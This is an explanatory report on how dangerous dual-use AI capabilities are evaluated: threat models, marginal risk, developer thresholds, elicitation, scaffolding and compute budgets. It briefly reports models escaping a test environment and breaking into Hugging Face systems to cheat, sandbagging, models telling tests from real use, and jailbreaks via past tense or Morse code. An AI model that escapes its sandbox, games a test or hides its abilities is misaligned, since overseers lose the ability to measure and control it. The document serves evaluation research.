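# Evaluating dual-use AI capabilities under uncertainty

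## What a dual-use capability evaluation tries to establish

A dual-use capability is an AI system's ability that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that finds software flaws helps both companies that want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them. A model that troubleshoots laboratory work helps vaccine researchers and might help someone trying to grow a pathogen. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), whether a capability is used legitimately or harmfully depends on context, safeguards and the user's intent.

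A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release a system, to whom, and with which safeguards. The evidence is nearly always incomplete. Evaluators will not, for example, build a weapon to check whether a model's advice works. Instead, they use substitutes such as exam questions, simulated computer networks, or volunteers doing harmless tasks, and then have to infer what would happen in the situations they could not test.

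Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a capability becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Whether a skill is dangerous therefore depends on what was preventing the harm before the model existed, and many impressive skills don't meet this definition. For example, a model that writes excellent propaganda doesn't weaken the relevant constraint if what the propagandist really lacks is an audience that trusts him.

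### Capability, propensity and risk

It is easy to confuse a system's capability (whether it can do something) with its propensity (whether it will) or the risk (what harm is likely to follow).

A model can have the propensity to take a dangerous action without the capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests for this by giving models simulated tools that stand in for dangerous abilities and putting them under pressure in 5,874 scenarios across cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself). The models frequently chose the high-risk tool, although they could not have carried out the action unaided. It is less clear how well choosing a simulated tool predicts using a real one, but the experiment shows that whether a model can take a dangerous action and whether it would are separate questions.

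Propensities also affect the results of capability tests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. Their average values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both get the question wrong even if they can do the sums. In the usual statistical model of a test, more ability always means a better chance of success. In this example, however, the chance of success is close to 1 inside an ideal band of risk aversion and drops to about one half at both outer limits of the band. The paper's experiments cover four such propensities, and systems with similar capability profiles performed differently because their propensities differed.

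When a model fails a test of a dangerous capability, there are at least two possible explanations. It may be unable to do the task, or it may have refused, hedged, or given up early because its developer trained it to be careful. This is one reason evaluators like to test a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model without the trained refusals.

Risk is even further removed from what an evaluation measures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition in an international safety standard, where risk is the probability and severity of harm to people. The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula from national security, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Capability is part of threat, along with the actors and their intentions. A model could therefore be very good at finding flaws in hospital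 software and add little risk in a country whose hospitals patch their systems every week. The formula is more useful as a reminder than as a calculation, since few people could defend numbers for its factors. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, likewise treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm, since actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what its user intends, and whether a filter checks its output.

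In misuse, a human supplies the intent, so the model's tendency to refuse counts only as a safeguard that the human may get around. Autonomous systems can cause harm without a human intending it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had, without being asked to, escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the episode as a case in which dangerous capability and misalignment (a model not behaving as its developers intended) compounded each other.

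### Who does the evaluating

Developers test their own models and have large advantages in doing so, because they have the model itself, know what went into its training, and have seen every earlier result. The UK government tests models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of its technology ministry, and the US government does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. There are also independent groups such as METR, a California non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own.

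*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, notes that developers withhold much of what they know about training data and internal tests, sometimes for good reasons such as security and intellectual property. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public. An outside evaluator may therefore be studying an older, less capable model than the developer's best, with less information about it than the developer has.

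### Two errors, and who pays for them

An evaluation can miss a capability that the system has (a false negative) or report one that it lacks (a false positive).

After a false negative, the developer releases the system without the safeguards it needed. Most of the people harmed had no part in that decision, such as patients of a hospital that an attacker has shut down. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure because many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to spend money preventing them. They add that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

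A false positive loses the developer sales and time. It also harms the people who would have used the system well, who are easy to forget because nothing visibly goes wrong. CSIS reports that in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. Restricting such systems because of a mistaken test result would leave those vulnerabilities open for longer. False alarms also wear out the people who have to act on them.

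False negatives and false positives have different causes. One genuine success shows that a capability exists, but no number of failures fully rules it out, so an evaluator can produce a false negative simply by not trying hard enough. A false positive occurs when the test overstates the model's ability, for example because the model saw the answers during training or used a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question. Even a genuine success, if it happens only once, may be weak evidence that a user could rely on the model. The Federation of American Scientists uses the term "capability–reliability gap" for cases where a model can perform a task but not consistently enough for anyone to deploy it.

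Neither a false positive nor a false negative is inherently the worse error, and the choice of which to risk affects every later decision, including where to set a capability threshold (a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards). In 2025 several developers risked a false positive to avoid a false negative. They added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons work.

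### Five sources of uncertainty

Evaluators usually run a task only a few times. Suppose a model completes a particular computer intrusion once in fifty attempts. Ten test runs will all fail about 80% of the time, but a patient attacker can run the model five hundred times.

Evaluators may also fail to draw out what the model can do. Elicitation is the work of getting a system to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training, and small details can make it fail. Bengio and colleagues recount that researchers got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. An evaluator who asked only in the present tense would have recorded a refusal and might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. A model may also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

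Tests also differ from the real tasks they stand for. A model that does well on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, has not shown that it can practise law, and the Federation of American Scientists makes the same point about virology questions and harmful biological work. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety can differ by about 5–20 percentage points between test formats, so a developer who uses only multiple-choice questions misjudges the safety of a model that people will use in open conversation. More realistic tests would help up to a point, but a safe test cannot reproduce a classified network or an advanced weapons laboratory. After the Hugging Face break-in, CSIS argues that evaluators shouldn't try to reproduce such settings perfectly.

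Evaluators don't know who will use the system, or in what circumstances. A model might explain uranium enrichment quite well, but a novice without centrifuges couldn't act on the explanation, while a state that already has engineers and a civilian nuclear industry could gain the knowledge it was missing. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, so evaluators often don't write down their guess about users.

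Finally, the system changes after the test. Say a developer tests a model as a chatbot in March, then connects it to a web browser and a code-running tool in June. The March result no longer describes the product. A result can go out of date even if the model itself stays the same, because developers get a growing share of their gains from letting a model use more computing power while it answers. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and retrain it, and nobody can recall it.

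These sources of error do not cancel out. Too few runs, weak elicitation and later improvements mostly lead evaluators to underestimate a capability, while a test that differs from the real task, or a wrong guess about users, can lead them to underestimate or overestimate it.

### Three older traditions

AI evaluators borrow from professions that have been judging hidden abilities and intentions from partial evidence for much longer. Each profession developed its methods for its own problem.

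Intelligence analysts must tell a government what to expect from a secretive rival, using fragmentary evidence that the rival may have partly planted. Their well-known errors include both underestimating and overestimating a threat. In September 1962, American analysts judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would place nuclear missiles in Cuba, and a spy plane photographed the launch sites the following month. In October 2002, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Such failures led analysts to compare competing explanations and to state separately how probable a judgment is and how well founded it is. With an AI model, most gaps in the evidence come from thin testing rather than concealment, and evaluators can rerun the model a thousand times under slightly different conditions, which no spy agency can do with a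 rival.

Arms-control verification starts with a declaration. A state tells the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, what nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors check. Their job is narrower than an intelligence analyst's because they have a definite statement to confirm or refute. But they can miss whatever the declaration leaves out. Until 1991, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. A developer that publishes test results and promises about its model is making something like a declaration. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, but there is no comparable way to count an ability, especially one that comes with every copy of a model's file.

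Red-teaming is the search for weak points in one's own plans. The name comes from military exercises in which some officers play the enemy. In AI testing, people or programs play the adversary. A red team succeeds when it finds something that the owner can fix, and unlike a fixed set of questions, its members can adapt their attacks to the system in front of them. Red-teaming is less reliable for showing that there is nothing to find. Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not mean that those risks are low, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or few resources. The results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

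### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be in the world. The gap exists partly because many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. Even a sound benchmark may not predict behaviour in use. In one study, models tuned to sound warm became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. People also put general-purpose systems to so many uses that no tester can foresee every way they might fail.

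The gap can go in either direction. The same review reports that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, but also that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model that does well on tidy exercises can fail at messy real work, and a determined user can find capabilities that a short test missed. An evaluator therefore can't lower or raise every score by a standard amount. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reaches a similar result on a smaller scale. The difference between formats goes in one direction for safety and the other for capability, and its size can't be predicted from results in one format.

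There seems to be fairly wide agreement that the gap exists. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's website for AI policy, describes an emerging consensus across countries that otherwise regulate AI quite differently, although it relies on the same international review and so adds little independent evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says more bluntly that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Its example is a system that was released before anyone discovered that it consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code.

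More than a hundred participants from 13 countries took up the subject again in Singapore in May 2026. By then there were better benchmarks and more outside audits, and several developers were reporting that they could no longer exclude high biological or cyber risk. The participants kept the sentence about ruling out capabilities word for word. They added that, as a consequence, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate it.

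## Turning a feared harm into a testable claim

A worry such as "this model could help criminals attack hospitals" is too vague to test because almost any result would be compatible with it. Evaluators make it testable by writing a threat model, which describes a path to harm by specifying who acts, with what resources, through which steps, and to what outcome. They then state which results would count for or against the claim that the AI system makes that path feasible.

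The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes much of this work in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines for developers. The current text is a second public draft, and consultation closed in March 2025. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* shows no final version.

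### Writing the threat model

The evaluator has to say how bad an outcome must be to count, and even a single company may use more than one threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would meet the legal threshold but fall far below the one in the company's own policy.

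The next step is to specify the actor. NIST points out that a criminal gang and a state might use automated discovery of software flaws in quite different ways, so the same capability needs a separate threat model for each. CSIS compares an actor's position to a ladder leading up to a gate, which is the point at which the harm becomes feasible. The gate's height represents how hard that point is to reach, regardless of how much damage would follow. The actor's existing money, skills, equipment and contacts are rungs on the ladder. The model may add a few more, and the evaluator wants to know whether they are enough to reach the gate.

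How much a model's help matters depends on where the actor is stuck. According to NIST, harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. For example, a criminal might already be able to buy stolen passwords but not know what to do once inside a company's network. A model that writes convincing phishing emails would save this person a few hours, but one that can move from one machine to the next would remove the obstacle that was keeping the company safe.

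CSIS lists six things that an evaluation should measure:

1. the harmful outcome and its threshold
2. the actor and the resources the actor already has
3. the obstacle that the model takes away or lowers
4. how much faster, larger, more dependable or harder to detect the harm becomes, or how much less skill it takes
5. what people must still do themselves, and the physical limits they still face
6. any help that the same capability gives to defenders

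The remaining constraints are easy to leave out, and a report that omits them makes it look as if removing one bottleneck is enough to produce a weapon. But an evaluator can fill in all six and still lack a claim that a test could refute. They also need to state what they expect to observe, such as "With this model, people with a year of IT training can take over this simulated company network within a week, and without it they can't." If half of the people without the model also succeed, the claim is false, even if the people with the model found it helpful.

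### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The comparison in that example measures what NIST calls marginal risk, the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. If an actor's chance of success is p₀ with the other available tools and p₁ with those tools plus the model, the model adds p₁ − p₀. NIST tells developers to count existing AI models among the other tools and to consider physical barriers and society's defences.

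The result depends heavily on which tools count as "otherwise available". Suppose a novice's chance of success was 1% with the tools of 2021, is 4% with last year's public AI models, and would be 5% with a new one. The new model adds four percentage points compared with the 2021 tools but only one compared with last year's models. If every developer measures against the latest rival model, the novice's chance could rise from 1% to 20% without any of them reporting an increase of more than one point.

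OpenAI avoids this by measuring how much its models help novices in biology and chemistry compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline shows how dangerous AI tools have become in total, but less about what one more release would change. It is also getting harder to recreate, since ordinary search engines now return AI-written answers.

OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change publicly, and it remains more protective than the other developer.

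### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. For these weapons, the four thresholds compare as follows.

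| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model must do | Which weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the novice to create them | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop them, or complete the engineering or synthesis cycle with no human involved | Highly dangerous novel threats (with an expert); regulated or novel biological threats (with nobody) |
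| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" them to make or obtain the weapons and deploy them | Non-novel weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier | Novel weapons that could do catastrophic harm |

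OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar, but only CB-1 includes deployment. A model that helped a novice make a known agent but not spread it might therefore count as High without reaching CB-1. OpenAI also names its baseline, while Anthropic uses "significantly" in its definition without specifying what it is relative to.

For cyberattacks, a model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets from start to finish. This definition doesn't specify an actor. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses nearly the same words but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations", which gives an evaluator a much better idea of whom to test. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High wording vague and objects that AI might massively boost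 human attackers before it automates anything. The word "including" arguably covers that case, but a developer could still choose to read the threshold narrowly.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention". When OpenAI placed its model Astra at this level in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* paraphrased this condition as "without a person guiding each step", which seems weaker. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the wording may soon change.

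### How the wording decided the Mythos 5 result

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted and goes only to vetted partners. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model did not cross CB-2, the threshold that concerns well-resourced teams.

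These statements are consistent because CB-2 is about replacing expertise. Anthropic found Mythos 5 too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most forms of world-class expertise. But it thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. If CB-2 had used the verb from CB-1, "significantly helping" such a team would have been enough to cross the threshold, and Mythos 5 would probably have crossed it on the same evidence. OpenAI's Critical threshold is harder to apply to this evidence because "enable an expert" could mean making something possible or making it easier.

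Testing whether a model can substitute for world-leading specialists is reasonable, but a threshold that counts only substitution misses part of the marginal risk. If such specialists are what most teams lack, a model that replaces them increases the number of teams that could succeed, whereas a model that only saves time mostly helps teams that already have them. But doubling each team's chance of success leads to as many expected weapons as doubling the number of equally capable teams.

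The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed CB-2 came from a harmless planning exercise. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40–95 working days without AI. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. However, all six teams had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far apart they would have been without it. It also didn't require anyone to make a plan work in a laboratory.

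Anthropic called the CB-2 judgment much less clear for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and thought the model might now be able to substitute for world-class experts in a few areas. Whether a few areas are enough to meet the threshold depends on which expertise is the main barrier, and the definition doesn't specify that. Anthropic added new filters on frontier biology research to Fable 5 even though it judged that the model fell short of CB-2.

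It also said that it could not be fully confident either way about CB-1, but in this case it assumed that the model had the capability and applied the matching protections.

A yes-or-no threshold also hides differences between actors. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people who already have expertise.

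### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

Once evaluators have a claim, they need a task to test it with. A test task can rule the capability out if anything able to do the harmful task could also do the test task, because failing the test then implies being unable to do the harmful task. It can rule the capability in if anything able to do the test task could also do the harmful task, but few tasks meet both conditions.

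Virology questions are mainly useful for ruling out a dangerous capability. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses probably can't guide someone through growing one, although a model with web access might look up what it doesn't know. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model can help with laboratory work. A test of a full attack on a realistic, defended computer network is more informative when the model succeeds. Success nearly demonstrates the capability itself, while failure may just mean that the simulated network was harder than many real ones.

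This is why OpenAI notes that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. It is also why NIST suggests that developers start with cheap automated tests, which may indicate that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and use more precise, more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. In its advice on red teams, NIST adds that a proxy task (a safer or cheaper task that stands in for the harmful one) should be at least as easy as the real outcome. Failure on a harder proxy is only weak evidence that a model can't achieve the real outcome.

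There is usually more than one route to the harm. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a blog post by the AI security company Irregular, treats a threat model as a collection of alternative sets of capabilities. A system poses the threat if it has every capability in at least one set. Suppose there are two routes into a company, one that starts with deceiving an employee and one that starts with exploiting a software flaw, and both then require moving through the network. Showing that the model can't deceive employees rules out only the first route, while showing that it can't move through networks rules out both. To rule out a threat, evaluators should therefore look for a capability that every route requires and test it thoroughly.

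### Arguments that a model is unable to do harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. In an inability argument, the simplest kind, the developer argues that the system is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing, even without safeguards. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The main claim is that the model lacks capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Evaluators identify the ways the model might cause harm, derive proxy tasks from them, specify the test conditions, and report the results. A critic can then challenge a particular part of the argument, such as the choice of tasks, instead of debating whether the model "seems dangerous".

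The evidence at the bottom is mostly a record of failures, which support the claim at the top only if many other things are true. Intelligence analysts use an exercise called the key assumptions check in such situations. They write down their current judgment and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including what seems too obvious to mention. For each item, they ask why they believe it and what would show it to be wrong. Many of the analysts who misjudged Iraq in 2002 had assumed that it was hiding its weapons, so they took missing evidence as a sign of concealment. AI evaluators are tempted to make the opposite assumption, that a model lacks any capability the tests didn't find.

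Barnett and Thiergart (2024) apply similar scrutiny to AI in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify*, they argued that a safety case should explicitly state and justify the assumptions behind its evaluations. For tests of existing models, the main assumptions are that the threat models are complete, that the proxy tasks resemble the real ones, and that evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

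The later paper questions two premises common in safety cases. One is that a model that doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. Barnett and Thiergart's best counterexample is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. When researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several attempts. An inability argument based on the original result would have been wrong, even though the reported scores were accurate.

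The other premise is that milder "precursor" capabilities will appear early enough to serve as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart object that a dangerous capability might emerge between scheduled tests, or at the same time as its supposed precursor.

Like the participants in Singapore, they conclude that tests give only a lower bound on what a system can do. This is hard to dispute as a claim about everything a system might ever do. For misuse, though, they accept that evaluators only need to find what human attackers could find. They write that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, and that evaluators lose most of their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. A claim that a system lacks a capability is therefore easier to defend when it specifies a weak attacker.

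### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that its model would not enable a lone, moderately skilled attacker to shut down a mid-sized company's network if the attacker couldn't do so without the model. The evidence is that the model, working alone, failed in all 200 attempts to take control of a simulated company network. Four inferences connect this evidence to the claim.

When evaluators can't get a model to succeed and conclude that an attacker couldn't either, they assume that they drew out at least as much of its ability as the attacker would. This assumption is false if someone with ordinary skills gets the same model to pass the same test with a better prompt or a free tool from the internet.

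*The model can't take over the simulated network, so it can't take over a real one.* This assumes that the simulation is no harder than the networks of real mid-sized companies. To check, the developer could ask human security testers to attack both, with the companies' permission. If the testers regularly break into the real networks but fail in the simulation, the simulation is too hard, and the model's failures there are little evidence that it would fail against a real network.

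Even if a model can't complete a task alone, a person may be able to complete it with the model's help, because a moderately skilled attacker may be able to supply the step at which the model gets stuck. The model's failure rules this out only if such people can't fill the gaps, and a trial that compares people with and without the model could show that they can.

By concluding that no method of attack works because one method doesn't, the developer assumes that every practical route to a shutdown requires the ability it tested. A single report of real criminals causing a similar shutdown another way, such as by tricking a supplier into handing over access, would refute this assumption. The developer would then need to test that route too.

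Even if each of these four assumptions is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold is only about 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), assuming they are independent. If any of them is wrong, the claim might still be true, but the 200 failures no longer support it. More runs of the same test wouldn't help, because none of the assumptions is about the number of runs.

### Fixing the pass mark before testing

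The developer also has to decide which score would count as having the capability. Irregular suggests grouping tasks by difficulty, plotting the success rate at each level, and choosing a threshold in advance, such as a 10% success rate. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its curve crosses that threshold.

Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of tasks at level 1, 70% at level 2, 30% at level 3, 12% at level 4 and 3% at level 5, and level 4 is dangerous under the threat model. With a pass mark of 10%, the model has reached level 4, but with a pass mark of 50%, it has only reached level 2. Both marks sound sensible, so a developer that sees the results before setting the mark can choose its conclusion. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who want to release a product will find good reasons to doubt an inconvenient result and rarely examine a convenient one as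 closely.

The threat model should determine the mark. An attacker who succeeds with probability p on each try, and can make n independent tries, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 10% per try, twenty tries give an 88% chance. If the target notices the first failure and locks the attacker out, the chance stays at 10%. A developer that accepts a 10% chance in that case would need a mark of about 0.5% per try to keep the overall chance the same for an attacker with twenty tries.

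OpenAI sets such marks, which it calls indicative thresholds, before it runs its automated tests, but it doesn't treat them as binding. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, makes an overall judgment that also considers how sound the tests were. Some discretion is sensible because a test can turn out to be broken, but discretion can also restore the freedom that the fixed mark was meant to remove. A developer could limit that freedom by listing beforehand which faults would justify setting a result aside.

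Some thresholds have no numerical cutoff. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 doesn't specify how often generalists with the model must match specialists before the model counts as a substitute. When two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team, Anthropic couldn't determine from the definition alone whether that was enough.

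## Red-teaming to find the most a system can do

Comparing a test score with a pass mark is only useful if the score is close to the best the model can do. To get such a score, evaluators use methods from red-teaming. Red teams have done different jobs in different professions, but few of those jobs involved measuring an ability.

### From war games to language models

Military red teams look for weaknesses in a plan. During the Cold War, American planners called the side that played the Soviet Union "red". A sponsor can spoil a red-team exercise by restricting the red team. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game, the retired Marine general commanding the red side sank much of the US fleet early. The organisers refloated the ships and limited what he could do next, and the US side won.

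Intelligence agencies use red teams to look for mistaken assumptions. Shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA set up a Red Cell, whose analysts argued for possibilities that their colleagues had dismissed or never considered.

In computer security, a red team breaks into a client's network to find flaws that the client can fix. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, a team from the US National Security Agency got into Pentagon networks using only publicly available tools. That limit made the exercise more informative, because it showed what a fairly ordinary attacker could do.

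AI evaluators took most of their methods from computer security. *NIST AI EO RFI Comments* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) traces red-teaming and "evals" to that community and describes the aim as finding dangerous abilities that developers didn't anticipate. Many early red teams for language models had the narrower task of provoking bad outputs, such as insults or instructions for crimes. A tester who gets a model to write bomb-making instructions has shown that its safeguards can fail, but the instructions may be wrong. A red team that measures capability tests how much the model can do once its safeguards are removed or bypassed.

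### Five ways to draw out more ability

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a system and what a determined user could draw out. Evaluators have five main ways to narrow it.

| What evaluators change | What it adds | What it costs | Which attacker it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a version without refusals or filters | Answers and actions that the public version withholds | The developer's cooperation, and a more dangerous system to run | Someone who has got past the safeguards or has the model's weights |
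| Have experts write the prompts | Clear goals, useful hints, help after a mistake | Specialists' time | A skilled and patient user |
| Add tools and surrounding software | The ability to run code, search, keep notes and retry | Engineering time, and more connections to the outside world | Someone who can download or write such software |
| Allow more computation | Longer and more thorough attempts | Money and hours for every run | Someone willing to spend heavily on one target |
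| Train the model further | New or stronger skills | Hardware, training data and specialist engineers | A group with the weights and a machine-learning team |

#### Removing refusals

Governments often depend on developers to provide a version of the system without safeguards. The UK's AISI, for example, can have a developer's misuse filters switched off because it is a trusted testing partner.

How realistic a test without safeguards is depends on how hard the safeguards are to defeat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. But for some types of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. A test without safeguards is therefore a good guide to what a persistent expert could do with the less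 protected model, but a poor guide to what a casual user could do with the better protected one. The difference may not last, since in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that gets past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. Evaluators do best to measure ability without safeguards and report separately how much effort it takes to defeat them.

#### Expert prompting

Prompts can lower a model's performance without anyone noticing. In one AISI cyber test in July 2026, a mistake in the task prompt led agents (models that work through many steps on their own) to wrongly conclude that no solution existed within the rules. If they had given up, their scores would have reflected the prompt more than their ability.

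Good prompting takes someone who knows both the subject and the model. But testers who adjust their prompts on the same tasks they report results for will fit the prompts to those tasks and overstate what the model can do on others. They can avoid this by developing the prompts on one set of tasks and measuring on another.

#### Tools and surrounding software

A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools or break a problem into parts. AISI used SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, to compare models with a basic scaffold against the best agents from outside developers. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model with a basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation of models. An evaluator who used only the basic scaffold would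 therefore have found less capability in a new model than people could already get from an old one.

In the report's most recent tests, the two showed signs of converging. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, or whether the benchmark has become too easy and developers haven't yet built good scaffolds for the newest models. Barnett and Thiergart cite a large gain from better software on CyberSecEval 2, but that result also comes from an older model. Evaluators should therefore remeasure the effect of scaffolding for each new model.

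Sometimes evaluators hold back tools on purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which models estimated where 1,697 anonymised Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. The posts dated from 2010 but came from real people, so Anthropic restricted the models' web searches and told them not to identify anyone. The six models had median errors of about 20 to 31 kilometres. Anthropic suspects that the restrictions lowered the scores and made the models look more alike than they are. It is cautious about checking, because eliciting the models' full capability would mean building files on real people.

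#### More computation

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. In July 2026 AISI published results on seven benchmarks for a range of token budgets. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate*, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased success rates on software engineering tasks by about 25%.

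On a medical benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI found that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is slow or absent. This suggests that large budgets matter much more for cyber tests than for tests of laboratory advice.

Longer tasks also need disproportionately more computation. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. On these rough figures, doubling the length of a task about triples the tokens it needs. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, which are often the ones in the threat model. Newer models also gain more from extra computation than older ones, so the same cap understates their ability more and makes progress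 look slower than it is.

AISI's estimates of cyber progress in early 2026 used a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks. Without the cap, AISI could no longer have calculated a reliable limit for the models' abilities, because none of the suite's tasks were hard enough.

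Results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI describes as its hardest so far, show how much a token cap can matter. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run. The median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens at a cost of $168. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through, after it had spent roughly $6. An attacker who wanted a company's research would be unlikely to stop there.

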